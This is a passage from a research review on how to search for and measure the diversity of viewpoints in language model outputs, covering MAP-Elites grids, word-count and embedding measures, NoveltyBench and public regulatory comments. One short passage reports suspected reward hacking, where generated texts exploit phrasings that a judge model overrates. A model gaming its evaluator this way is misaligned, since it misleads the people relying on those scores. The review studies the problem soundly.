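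Bradley and colleagues divided the only trait in that task, sentiment, into 20 cells from negative to positive. The search began with three example texts, one positive, one neutral and one negative. To make a new text, the program prompted a language model with a few existing ones. A second model then judged whether the text was a high-quality opinion on the topic and whether it was positive or negative. The probabilities of its answers determined the text's quality score and its cell. Other tasks used stories about a spy and a politician, with genre and type of ending as the traits.

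After 2,000 rounds, the method scored higher than all four simpler methods on the sum of quality over the grid. But the same kind of AI feedback that guided the search also supplied this score, so the human ratings are a more important test. Two people read each text without knowing which method had produced it, rated its quality from 1 to 5, and put it in one of three categories. The human version of the score rewards a set of texts for having good examples in every category:

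| Method | Human score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity search | 0.772 | 3.90 |
| Sampling from a fixed prompt with the three examples | 0.767 | 4.13 |
| The same with the examples shuffled | 0.696 | 3.50 |
| Search for quality only | 0.650 | 3.53 |
| Search without selection | 0.606 | 3.30 |

The search had a negligible advantage over a fixed prompt, in a comparison of only 15 texts per method. The raters, who were the paper's co-authors and some of their colleagues, thought the fixed prompt's texts were better written. The fixed prompt may have done well because its three examples already covered the range of sentiment. In a comparison on poems, asking GPT-4 for a randomly chosen genre and tone did about as well as a guided version of the search. If the designer can name every cell, asking for each one may be enough.

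The model and a human rater put a text in the same category 73% of the time, as often as two human raters did. At the top of the range, the model's quality scores no longer tracked human ratings. Bradley and colleagues suspect reward hacking through phrasings that the model scores too highly.

### What later work has added

*Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) still treated novelty search and MAP-Elites as future directions for generating ideas with language models. Some newer work uses them, but for tasks other than representing opinions. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) evolves debaters' prompts within seven preset families, such as "Rationality" and "Emotional Appeal". These are styles of persuasion that a debater could use to argue either side.

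Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, evolved programs that fight each other inside a simulated computer. With the same number of model calls, a search using four language models filled 80.6% of the grid, compared with 63.0% for one model. Using several models might also widen a search for viewpoints, although Kim and colleagues found that different models often have the same new ideas. The fights in *DEI* also gave an objective test of each program.

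Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, come closer to the problem of opinions. They wanted simulated people who span the full range of traits and attitudes, including rare ones. Their search doesn't evolve the personas directly but evolves the code that writes them:

1. A language model expands a short topic into a questionnaire with two or three axes of difference, and questions for each axis.
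2. The code writes 25 personas for that topic.
3. A model plays each persona and answers the questions on a five-point scale.
4. Six measures show how widely the answers spread along the axes.
5. Another model revises the code, and the search keeps the versions that do best.

On ten new questionnaires, the best code covered 82% of the space of possible answers, and the next-best method covered 73%. Paglieri and colleagues also compared 100 personas with 1,000 people's answers to a standard personality test. The personas covered 62.9% of the human range, compared with 54.1% for the best alternative and 91.1% for a separate group of people. Nearly all the personas (98%) fell within the range of real answers, so searching for breadth produced few unrealistic ones. Paglieri and colleagues suggest this is partly because the language model writing the personas tends strongly toward the average.

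A second test looked at personas' reasons, which are closer to opinions than personality is. Personas reacted to two imaginary products, a meal-delivery app and a relocation assistant, and a model collected their complaints into one list. One complaint was that people in shared flats don't have enough fridge space for a week's meals. The evolved personas raised 76.9% of the listed complaints about the app and 78.9% of those about the assistant, compared with 73.8% and 73.7% for personas from a carefully written prompt.

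This is some evidence that varying people along a few axes can bring out objections that nobody chose as an axis. But the gain over the prompt was small, and for the app it was within the margin of error. The list also contained only complaints that one of the tested methods had produced, so it can't show how many real customers' complaints were missing.

### Contested questions have no goal to check

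Lehman and Stanley write that novelty search is best suited to problems with a deceptive goal, an intuitive way to describe behavior, and natural limits on what behaviors are possible. Opinions may well meet the first condition. Under OP-GRPO, a response that replaces a listed view with the residents' vote scores lower, even if the vote is the start of a better answer. Arguments tend to develop in stages. A clumsy demand to "ask the people who live there" might lead to a careful proposal for each street to vote after a trial closure. A strict quality score could eliminate the clumsy version before anyone improved it, while novelty search could keep it long enough to be improved. This is the best argument for applying novelty search to opinions, but the experiments above don't test it.

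The third condition is much harder to meet. Walls and physics limit what a robot can do, but a language model can propose almost anything with equal ease. The space of possible opinions is therefore more like the open maze, where novelty search usually failed.

Even in the open maze, a program could tell when a run had succeeded. A contested question has no exit to reach, so nobody could report a result like 39 successes in 40 runs. Someone has to judge whether each new view is defensible, and the novelty score doesn't help with that judgment.

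Failures also matter more when training a language model than when searching for a robot that reaches a goal. Thousands of robots hitting walls waste only computing time, because the researcher keeps the one that succeeds. Rewarding a language model for novelty during training makes it more likely to give strange answers to the people who use it. Novelty search is therefore better suited to collecting candidate viewpoints that people check before use than to directly rewarding a model's answers.

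### Chosen axes also close the space

Unlike a reference set, a grid has no list of approved views, so any text can enter, including an argument its designer never imagined. But the designer still decides which differences count. *Agent Spaces* (2021) notes that the diversity novelty search achieves in general depends on "the beliefs of the practitioner".

Suppose a designer runs MAP-Elites on the car-free streets question with a single axis, from closing many more streets (cell 1) to reopening the closed ones (cell 5). With invented quality scores, the result might be:

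| Viewpoint | Cell | Quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand broadly, for cleaner air | 1 | 0.8 | Kept |
| Flood the streets and use canoes | 1 | 0.2 | Discarded |
| Expand with exemptions, for people who need a car | 2 | 0.8 | Kept |
| Close streets at weekends only, to learn the effects | 3 | 0.8 | Kept |
| Let the residents of each street vote | 3 | 0.7 | Discarded |
| Keep access, for the shops | 4 | 0.8 | Kept |
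| Keep access, for deliveries | 4 | 0.7 | Discarded |
| Reopen closed streets, to relieve poorer districts | 5 | 0.8 | Kept |

Every cell in the grid is full, so coverage looks complete, but two defensible viewpoints are missing. One of them, the case for deliveries, is missing because the axis records positions and not reasons. That puts it in the same cell as the case for the shops, and a cell can keep only one of them.

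The residents' vote is missing because its supporters reject the axis. They think residents should decide how many streets to close, whatever the answer turns out to be. The judge model still has to place the text somewhere and will most likely put it in the middle, even though its supporters don't hold a moderate view. This is the same kind of error as describing a robot only by its distance from the goal. A left-to-right grid would also misplace anyone who thinks left and right are the wrong way to divide the question.

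OP-GRPO would give the vote no credit but leave it in the response, whereas MAP-Elites removes it from the collection. If the vote had scored 0.9, it would have replaced weekend closures, and the collection would have lost a different viewpoint.

A second axis for who should decide would give the vote its own cell, but somebody has to think of that axis first. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that a search that varies a story's genre won't explore first-person and third-person narration unless the designer adds that as an axis. When their only axis was whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories neglected how the two characters interacted. Adding every axis that might matter isn't practical, since six axes with five bins each make 15,625 cells.

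A program could instead compare texts by their embeddings, so that nobody has to name an axis. Bradley and colleagues tried this on the opinions about vegetables, using four versions of their search. In all four, people gave lower scores when the search used embeddings than when it used named axes, for example 0.31 against 0.62 with the usual starting examples. Each score came from only five texts. An embedding also has a built-in measure of similarity, which depends on its training data and is harder to inspect than a named axis.

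Bradley and colleagues' other solution is to have a language model propose the axes, as Paglieri and colleagues do. This makes it easy to set up a search on any topic, but a model can overlook an axis just as it can overlook a viewpoint. If asked how opinions on car-free streets differ, it would probably suggest support for closures and concern for business as axes. If it left out the question of who should decide, the search could fill every cell and still have no place for the residents' vote.

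## Can variety be measured without a list?

Novelty search and diversity rewards both need a program that scores how much the texts in a set differ. Researchers use similar programs to check whether a model's answers have become less varied. Some of these programs count words, some compare embeddings, and some use a second model to test whether two texts mean the same thing.

Suppose a model answers the question about car-free streets four times. Three answers are exact copies of "Close more streets because the air will be cleaner", and the fourth is "Residents should vote since they live with it". In a second set, paraphrases replace two of the copies:

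- Close more streets because the air will be cleaner
- Banning cars from additional roads would reduce pollution
- Extend pedestrian zones so everyone can breathe easily
- Residents should vote since they live with it

Both sets express two viewpoints, so a measure of viewpoints should give them the same score.

### Counting words

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. Distinct-n is the share of a set's n-grams that are different:

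$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

The first set has 35 words, 17 of them different, so its distinct-1 score is 0.49. In the second set no word repeats, so it scores 1.00, which is also the most that four different viewpoints could score.

Self-BLEU has the same weakness. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, and researchers designed it to compare a machine translation with a human one. Self-BLEU averages it over all pairs in the set:

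$$\text{self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \text{BLEU}(s_i, s_j)$$

A lower score means more variety. In the first set, half the pairs are identical and the other half share nothing, so the average is 0.5. With the paraphrases, the average drops to 0, the best possible score.

Length also affects word counts. Distinct-n falls as texts get longer, because words like "the" keep coming back. A corrected version divides the number of different words, $N$, by the number one would expect from drawing $C$ words at random from a vocabulary of $V$:

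$$\frac{N}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

Some researchers instead add up the model's uncertainty about each word. Li and colleagues point out in *SetPO* that this has the opposite bias, because the total grows with the response's length whether or not the response contains a new idea.

### Distances between embeddings

Embeddings are less sensitive to wording. The most common measure that uses them is the mean pairwise distance:

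$$\text{distance} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\right)$$

where $e_i$ is the vector for response $i$. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the vote have a similarity of 0 to the other answers. The first set then scores 0.50. If the paraphrases have a similarity of 0.8 to one another, the second set scores 0.60, so rewording still earns something.

The average can also rank a set with fewer views above a set with more. Four answers split evenly between two unrelated views score 0.67, while four answers that each express a different view, with a similarity of 0.4 between every pair, score 0.60.

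*The Vendi Score* (2022) introduced a measure that avoids this problem. It puts the similarities in a matrix $K$, with 1s on the diagonal, and finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$. These add up to 1, and there is one large eigenvalue for each large group of similar texts. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

The result is an effective number of different responses. It ranges from 1, when all the texts are the same, to $n$, when no two have anything in common. For the three copies and the vote, the eigenvalues are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, and the score is about 1.75. It is below 2 because one answer is three times as common as the other. The two evenly split views score 2.0 and the four different views 3.26, so the score ranks these three sets correctly. But the paraphrases raise the score from 1.75 to 2.52,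 so the Vendi Score also counts rewording as variety.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 embedding-based measures of diversity in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They separated diversity into variety (how many categories a set contains), balance (how evenly the texts are spread over them) and disparity (how different the categories are). They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in only one of these components, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. No measure responded to just one component. The best measure overall, which builds a network from the embeddings, had an average rank correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi Score. Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance at all.

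That advice seems sound, although their categories were topics, which embeddings capture much better than opinions. The results also depended on the embedding model. With one, the mean pairwise distance tracked balance well but variety badly, and with another it tracked both reasonably well.

Variety, balance and disparity matter differently for contested questions. Overton pluralism mainly requires variety, while distributional pluralism requires a particular balance, usually an uneven one. Rewarding disparity is risky because it favors outlandish views.

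### Counting meanings

Semantic entropy sorts responses into classes before measuring anything. Two responses belong to the same class if each entails the other. With $P(C)$ as the probability of class $C$,

$$H = -\sum_{C} P(C) \ln P(C)$$

Both sets score 0.56 if the shares of the responses serve as the probabilities and the entailment model recognizes the paraphrases. The exponential of 0.56 is 1.75, the same as the Vendi Score when every similarity is 0 or 1.

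In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) instead add up the model's probabilities for the responses in each class. This brings back a length effect, since a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a ten-token answer has a probability of about one in a thousand and a twenty-token answer about one in a million. A view that takes longer to state would therefore get almost no weight unless the program corrects for length.

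Mutual entailment also works poorly on essays. Two essays in favor of closing streets will nearly always each contain something the other leaves out, so neither entails the other. An alternative is to have a language model judge whether two responses are equivalent. *Intent Factored Generation* (Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) used this method to measure the variety of generated comments on news articles, and found that different judge models gave consistent results.

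*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) uses a more practical test, counting two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. To group answers into classes, it compares each new answer with a random member of every existing class and starts a new class if none matches. The score is the number of classes among $k$ answers, so both example sets score 2.

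The classifier that makes these comparisons was trained on 1,000 pairs labeled by the researchers. On 100 further pairs, its accuracy was 79% according to the main text and 71% according to the appendix. Errors at that rate can badly distort the count. If each comparison had an independent one-in-five chance of being wrong, ten wordings of a single answer would count as about two answers, and ten truly different answers as about five and a half. Real errors aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the count overstates variety when answers are alike and understates it when they differ.

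Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 1,100 prompts, with ten answers to each. GPT-4o averaged 2.9 distinct answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.8. Smaller models often gave more. For example, the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 averaged 5.7, compared with 3.0 for the 27-billion-parameter version.

Such numbers mean little without a comparison with people, a criticism that *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) makes of output measures in general. NoveltyBench includes answers from eight of its authors to 100 of the prompts. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, while all five published GPT-4o answers recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. All three models they tested roughly matched the human variety when the researchers kept a model's earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different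 one each time.

### Counting contradictions

A fourth approach looks for disagreement directly. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, use an entailment model to compare every pair of responses in both directions, and add up the results:

$$\text{NLI diversity} = \sum_{i \neq j} s_{ij}, \qquad s_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{contradiction} \\ 0 & \text{neutral} \\ -1 & \text{entailment} \end{cases}$$

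In both example sets, the three answers about clean air entail one another, which gives −6. The vote neither contradicts nor follows from them, so it adds nothing. If the fourth answer were "Keep access because shops depend on it", it would contradict the other three and raise the total to 0.

This rewards opposite positions but not different reasons for the same position, so four people who want to close streets for four unrelated reasons also score 0. Stasaski and Hearst tried giving neutral pairs a score of 1, which would credit both the vote and the extra reasons, but this version was much worse at detecting differences in content.

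The table shows how the two example sets score on each measure. The last three rows assume that the models make no mistakes.

| Measure | Copies and the vote | Paraphrases and the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Vendi Score | 1.75 | 2.52 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Distinct answers | 2 | 2 |
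| NLI diversity | −6 | −6 |

The measures that pass this test don't need a reference set, but they all still need a model to decide whether texts mean the same thing.

### Do the scores agree with human judgment?

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, ran an early test on the same principle as the example above. They asked crowd workers to write five responses to a prompt with content as different as possible, and then to choose one of the five and rephrase it five times. A good measure should separate the two kinds of set. The table gives the share of sets that each measure classified correctly with the best possible cutoff, where guessing would get 50%:

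| Measure | Story endings | Replies to comments | Completions of three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| Sentence-embedding distance | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Human ratings | 95% | 81% | 89% |

Word counts did much better in a second test, where a language model generated the sets at different temperatures. Distinct-n tracked the temperature more closely than human raters did. Tevet and Berant conclude that raising the temperature mostly changes a text's form rather than its content.

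On the replies to comments, the best version of Stasaski and Hearst's measure had a rank correlation of 0.62 with whether the writers had been aiming for variety. Human ratings had 0.63 and embedding distance 0.59, differences too small to separate the three. A perfect measure would reach only about 0.87 on this test, because the sets have just two labels. Counting entailments alone predicted people's diversity ratings as well as the full score did, so most of the measure's success came from detecting repetition rather than contradiction.

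Newer comparisons also favor measures of meaning. Tan and colleagues had people judge which of two models offered a wider range of ideas for solving practical problems with household objects. Chance-corrected agreement with these judgments was 0.56 for semantic entropy, 0.49 for embedding similarity and 0.34 to 0.37 for the word-based measures. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that conventional measures could not reliably detect when solutions to mathematics problems took different approaches. A judge model matched the human labels 85% of the time, compared with 80% agreement among human annotators.

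The choice of measure matters less for comparing methods than for comparing individual responses. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared judge models, embeddings and n-grams on about 58,000 responses. All three led to the same conclusions about which methods produced more variety, but they agreed much less about which of ten responses to the same prompt was the most novel. A diversity reward has to compare individual responses, so a measure that is good enough for comparing methods in a paper may be too noisy to train on. Karouzos and colleagues sensibly report four measures: embedding distance, word overlap, NLI diversity and the Vendi Score.

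Tevet and Berant noticed in a pilot that people gave low diversity ratings to sets that were varied but badly written, so they told later raters to ignore quality. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) suggests the same explanation for why people rated one method's output as less diverse than the automatic measure did. This tendency may be useful for viewpoints, because a rater who doesn't count the canoes as adding variety is taking validity into account, which none of the formulas above do.

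None of these tests used contested questions. A measure that can distinguish between two story endings may not work for opinions.

### Opposite views with similar embeddings

There is direct evidence that embeddings are poor at distinguishing opposed viewpoints. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) report an embedding similarity of 0.94 between the claim that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory and the claim that he is not. The first claim has a similarity of only 0.805 to the claim that he is the father of *quantum* theory. The opposed pair therefore gets a Vendi Score of 1.14, lower than the 1.38 for the pair that differs in subject.

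Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, found the same weakness on a larger scale. They used embedding models to find arguments that supported or attacked a claim. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best of the three they tried, 39.7% of the results were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Fine-tuning reduced this to 2%, but on another set of arguments it raised the share of results that took the requested side on the wrong topic from 5.6% to 12.9%. Someone could therefore train an embedding model to separate stances, as Fu and colleagues did for their matcher, but would have to check that it still recognized topics.

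A diversity reward that uses an ordinary embedding model gives responses to contested questions little credit for taking the other side and more for changing the subject.

### Where one view ends and another begins

Any count of views depends on how similar two answers must be to be treated as the same view. Suppose the three paraphrases have a similarity of 0.8 to one another and, more realistically than before, 0.6 to the residents' vote. With a threshold of 0.85, the set contains four views. At 0.7 it contains two, and at 0.5 it contains one.

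Entailment has a similar tradeoff. Wright and colleagues grouped the same claims by mutual entailment and by embedding similarity, then had a judge model check the results. Mutual entailment produced more coherent groups (4.17 out of 5, compared with 3.48), but about 14% of the claims it left ungrouped belonged in a group, compared with 0.4% for embedding similarity. A strict rule inflates the number of views, while a loose one hides real differences. Researchers can compare two models by applying the same rule to both, but the number of views is meaningful only in relation to that rule.

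### Absurd views count too

In every formula so far, replacing the residents' vote with the canoes would leave the score unchanged or raise it. So would replacing a true claim with a false one. A model that made up a new fact in each answer would look very diverse, and NLI diversity adds a point whenever a false statement contradicts a true one.

NoveltyBench has a second measure, utility, that includes quality. It assumes that a user looks at the answers in order, and after each one asks for another with probability $p$, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.8:

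$$\text{utility} = \frac{\sum_i \text{new}_i\, u_i\, p^{\,i-1}}{\sum_i p^{\,i-1}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the answer's quality from 1 to 10, and $\text{new}_i$ is 1 if the answer differs from all the earlier ones and 0 otherwise. If the answers about clean air and the vote have a quality of 8 and the one about canoes has a quality of 2, then three paraphrases of the clean air answer followed by a fourth answer score 4.10 when the fourth is about the vote, 3.06 when it is about canoes, and 2.71 when it is another paraphrase.

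Accounting for quality also changes the ranking of real models. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 gave the highest number of distinct answers among the 20 models, 6.7 out of ten, but its utility was lower than that of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which gave 3.2. But the canoes still get a little credit, and a reward model scores quality, the kind of evaluator that Kim and colleagues found to favor common arguments.

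### Comparing samples of different sizes

A larger sample usually contains more views, so comparing raw counts from samples of different sizes is unfair. Ecologists start from a family of measures called Hill numbers. If $p_i$ is the share of view $i$, then

$$D_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The order $q$ determines how much rare views count. At $q = 0$, the formula gives the number of views. As $q$ approaches 1, the result approaches the exponential of the entropy. At larger $q$, it depends mainly on the most common views. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi Score to other values of $q$.

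The choice of $q$ strongly affects how much minority views count. Suppose 97 of 100 answers give one view and the other three each give a different one. The effective number of views is 4 at $q = 0$, 1.18 at $q = 1$, and 1.06 at $q = 2$. For Overton pluralism, $q = 0$ is the natural choice because it gives a minority's view the same weight as the majority's, but $q = 0$ is also the most sensitive to sample size.

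Rarefaction corrects for size by working out how many views a smaller random sample would have contained. If view $i$ appears $n_i$ times among $n$ responses, the expected number of views in a sample of $m$ is

$$\sum_i \left[1 - \binom{n-n_i}{m} \Big/ \binom{n}{m}\right]$$

In the earlier example, 60 people held ten viewpoints on car-free streets. If a model gives six viewpoints in 20 answers, most of the gap comes from comparing 20 answers with 60 people, because a random 20 of those people would be expected to hold only 6.3 viewpoints. The unique rate in *Argument Collapse* corrects for group size in much the same way.

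Wright and colleagues argue that samples of equal size can still be unfair. A few hundred answers may capture nearly everything a repetitive model would ever give, but only a fraction of what a more varied one would. They therefore estimate how complete each sample is, using a refinement of the Good–Turing estimator:

$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{(n-1)\,f_1^2}{n\,\big(2f_2 + (n-1)\,f_1\big)}$$

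where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of claims that appear once and twice. For the 60 people this gives 0.93, in line with the earlier estimate that about 7% of the population holds an unlisted view. The researchers then discard claims at random from the more complete samples until all the samples are equally complete.

They applied this to 27 models released between late 2022 and August 2025. Each model answered 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons and the Berlin Wall. A language model split the answers into 70 million claims, and an entailment model grouped the equivalent ones. The score was the Hill number at $q = 1$.

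Variety increased over time in every model family except Qwen. The most varied model, GPT-5, had an effective average of 2,621 different claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for the top 40 Google results. Models that could draw on search results were more varied than those that relied on memory, and small models were more varied than large ones. When Wright and colleagues measured the same answers by average embedding similarity, the effects of search and model size disappeared, along with most of the increase over time.

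This is the most careful of the list-free measurements, and its results are more hopeful than those of most work on diversity collapse. But it counts claims rather than viewpoints, so a birthplace or a date counts as much as a reason for banning nuclear weapons. A model could score well by stating many facts while always taking the same side. Wright and colleagues also acknowledge that diversity must be considered alongside factual accuracy.

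### Variety of what?

In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) argues that no universal measure of diversity is possible, because people disagree about which differences matter. He proposes that the people affected by a model first state what they care about and how to score it. A program can then measure how the model's outputs vary in that respect.

His example is a request to Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse. By default, the model wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening words made the nurse male, more of the stories were about same-sex couples. A hundred default stories with different plots and settings could score high on every measure in the table above and still have almost no variety in who the nurse is.

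The argument also applies to contested questions. A researcher who cares about disagreement has to decide whether a viewpoint counts as new when its position differs, when its reasons differ, or only when both do, and then choose a matcher that can detect that difference.

Stating the concern in advance can leave out a kind of difference that nobody thought to name, as the axes of a MAP-Elites grid can. It is still less restrictive than a reference set. A rule that counts each new combination of position and reason would count the residents' vote and the canoes the first time a model mentioned them, even if nobody had thought of them before.

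## Are the extra views ones that anyone holds or could defend?

If a rule counts the view about canoes as readily as the one about the residents' vote, somebody still has to sort the defensible views from the rest. A reference set can't fully do this. A view on the list presumably has some support, but a view that matches nothing on the list gets the same validity score whether the model invented it or many people hold it and the list's makers missed it.

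Suppose that a share $v$ of a model's viewpoints are defensible, and that the list includes a share $c$ of those. If the matcher makes no mistakes and the list has no bad entries, then

$$\text{match rate} = v \times c$$

A match rate of 0.55 could mean that every view is defensible and the list includes 55% of them, or that the list is complete and 45% of the views are indefensible. Working out $v$ therefore requires a separate estimate of $c$.

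### How often people match one another

Human essays offer a rough estimate of how many of the models' views people hold. When Kim and colleagues told five models to vary their essays, between 47.6% and 60.3% of each model's distinct arguments in the *Times* debates matched a human argument. The human writers matched one another less often. In samples of up to five writers, 34.7% of their arguments matched another writer's, compared with 38.1% when all the writers in a debate were included. The second figure is the fairer comparison, because the models' arguments were also compared with a whole debate. If a view needed a match to count as genuine, most of the human writers' arguments would not qualify, and they would qualify less often than the models' arguments.

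The real gap may be wider, because the models' figure counts each distinct argument once, while the human figure counts it once for every writer who makes it. The rates at which the models recovered shared and one-off arguments imply that only about a fifth of the distinct human arguments had more than one author. The gap was small in the *Boston Review* forums, where 27.6% of the models' pooled arguments matched a human one and 21.4% of human arguments matched another in equal-sized samples.

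The human rate can't replace $c$ in the formula. If every human argument is defensible, $c$ is 0.38 for people, but using 0.38 for the models gives an impossible validity of 125% to 158%. The models' defensible arguments must therefore be easier to match than people's, which fits their tendency to produce common ones. The comparison still shows that a missing match is weak evidence against a view.

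The comparison has other limits too. The editors probably preferred writers who disagree, which would lower the human rate. Each person also wrote only one essay, while a model wrote a whole set and was told to make the essays differ. A closer comparison would use five different essays by one person, who might not believe all of them. And even if a model matched people more often than they match one another, the rest of its arguments could be nonsense.

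Reading the unmatched arguments helps a little. In the debate about Silicon Valley's influence on Washington, one such argument was that technology companies want to protect exploitative business models by dismantling labor protections. Another was that their influence favors confident technology users over vulnerable people who rely on human staff. None of the invited writers made either argument, but both are familiar from disputes about gig work and online-only public services, so the list was missing at least these two views that people hold.

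### Public comments on US regulations

American federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed regulation, invite comments from anyone, and answer the significant ones before finalizing it. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million of these comments from 2016 to 2026 and used some of them to test language models. Unlike survey participants, the commenters chose to take part, often because a proposed rule would affect them.

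The test covers 558 rulemakings, each with 5 to 100 provisions (individual requirements, permissions or bans). It works as follows:

1. A program groups near-identical comments, so that a letter-writing campaign counts once.
2. A language model splits a comment from each group into claims, each making one point about a provision. This produced 43,371 distinct human claims.
3. The model under test reads the provisions and writes the claims that members of the public are likely to submit.
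4. For each of these claims, an embedding model finds up to three of the most similar human claims about the same rulemaking.
5. GPT-4o mini labels each pair "same", "related", "different" or "opposing". Only "same" counts as a match.

In a blind check of 52 pairs, a person agreed with the judge's label on 86.5% of them. In the table, precision is validity measured against the human claims, and recall is coverage. The persona columns pool the claims a model wrote in the roles of seven kinds of commenter, such as a labor union or a regulated company.

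| Model | Precision | Recall | Precision, personas | Recall, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 20.5% | 27.0% | 21.0% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19.6% | 40.4% | 19.8% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 37.8% | 20.3% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 33.3% | 32.5% | 45.6% |

Personas raised recall mostly because they led the GPT models to write three to six times as many claims. They hardly changed precision, and asking a model to write as a union did not make it much more likely to reproduce what unions had said. Giving GPT-5 facts from comments on other rules raised its precision to 24.7% but lowered its recall to 28.6%. These models are all at least a year old, and newer ones may do better.

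At face value, 70% to 80% of the claims are ones that no commenter made. Spangher and colleagues also report how close those claims came to ones that commenters did make. The next table pools all claims instead of averaging over rulemakings, so the figure in its first row is lower than the precision above.

| Closest human claim | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the same point | 17.1% | 15.4% | 17.2% |
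| Takes the opposite side on the same point | 7.3% | 5.2% | 12.6% |
| Makes a different point | 60.8% | 62.2% | 55.3% |
| Nothing similar found | 14.8% | 17.2% | 14.8% |

Most of the extra claims are therefore about something people did raise. They also tend to be bland. Procedural claims, such as that a provision lacks clarity, made up 60.3% of all GPT-5 mini's claims, compared with 15.7% of human claims. Even if every matched claim was procedural, about half of the unmatched ones must have been too. Claims that opposed a provision outright made up 5.1% of the model's claims and 30.4% of human claims. A complaint that a definition is vague is easy to defend, but perhaps nobody cares enough to make it. Many of the extra claims are probably views that someone could defend but nobody holds.

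Short lists of human claims must explain some of the low precision. A quarter of the rulemakings had 16 or fewer human claims, while GPT-5 mini typically wrote about 46 regardless of how many the public had made. A match could also be missed if it was not among the three nearest claims. Nobody can tell whether 18% is low until someone works out a human baseline, the share of one commenter's claims that other commenters also made. The human comparison in *DOCKET* instead measures how often two commenters who addressed the same point took the same side, which was 75% of the time.

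### Asking people and experts

A tester could instead show people an unlisted view and ask whether they hold it, but the presentation could persuade them of it. For *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible various answers to commonsense questions were. Average ratings rose when people read a model's argument for the answer and fell when they read its argument against. Someone who reads a polished essay in favor of a residents' vote may likewise endorse the idea because of the essay.

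The tester can reduce this effect by showing only a one-sentence statement of the position and its reason. The tester should also include some absurd statements to measure how many people agree with anything. Suppose 1% of people support the residents' vote and another 2% carelessly tick "agree" on any statement. Among 300 respondents, the residents' vote would get about nine endorsements and the absurd canoe statement would get about six, a difference too small to rely on.

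Persuasion is less of a problem if the aim is to find out whether a view is defensible. If someone who had never considered a residents' vote thinks it reasonable after hearing the arguments for and against it, their answer is useful evidence that the view is defensible, though it shouldn't count as evidence that anyone already held it.

Researchers can avoid leading people by asking a fresh sample an open question. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) has a suitable design, although it was meant to evaluate summaries. For each of ten questions, 300 Americans wrote opinions, which models then summarized. Another 450 people wrote their own opinions before rating a summary. If a model had added a view that was missing from the first 300 opinions, a researcher could look for it in the other 450, and finding it there would confirm that someone holds it. A random sample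 of that size has a 99% chance of including someone who holds a view with 1% support. But that person might not mention it, so not finding the view would be weak evidence that nobody holds it.

Neither method works well for arguments that take expertise to assess or that nobody has made yet. Experts can judge these, and agencies already do something similar when they respond to public comments on proposed rules. They agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. One commenter wrote that a proposed restricted airspace would be active on fewer than 36 days a year, and the final rule limited its use to 36 days. But an agency is hardly a neutral judge of objections to its own proposal, and other experts have their own commitments. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that political and theoretical traditions differ in how they understand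 terms like "legitimate viewpoints" and "valid justification". A panel of traffic engineers and a panel of political philosophers might disagree about the residents' vote.

### Judge models and unfamiliar views

Only a judge model can practically check every new view during training. Wu and Bodhwani advise comparing such a model's verdicts with people's, particularly on views unfamiliar to the model, and the available evidence supports that advice.

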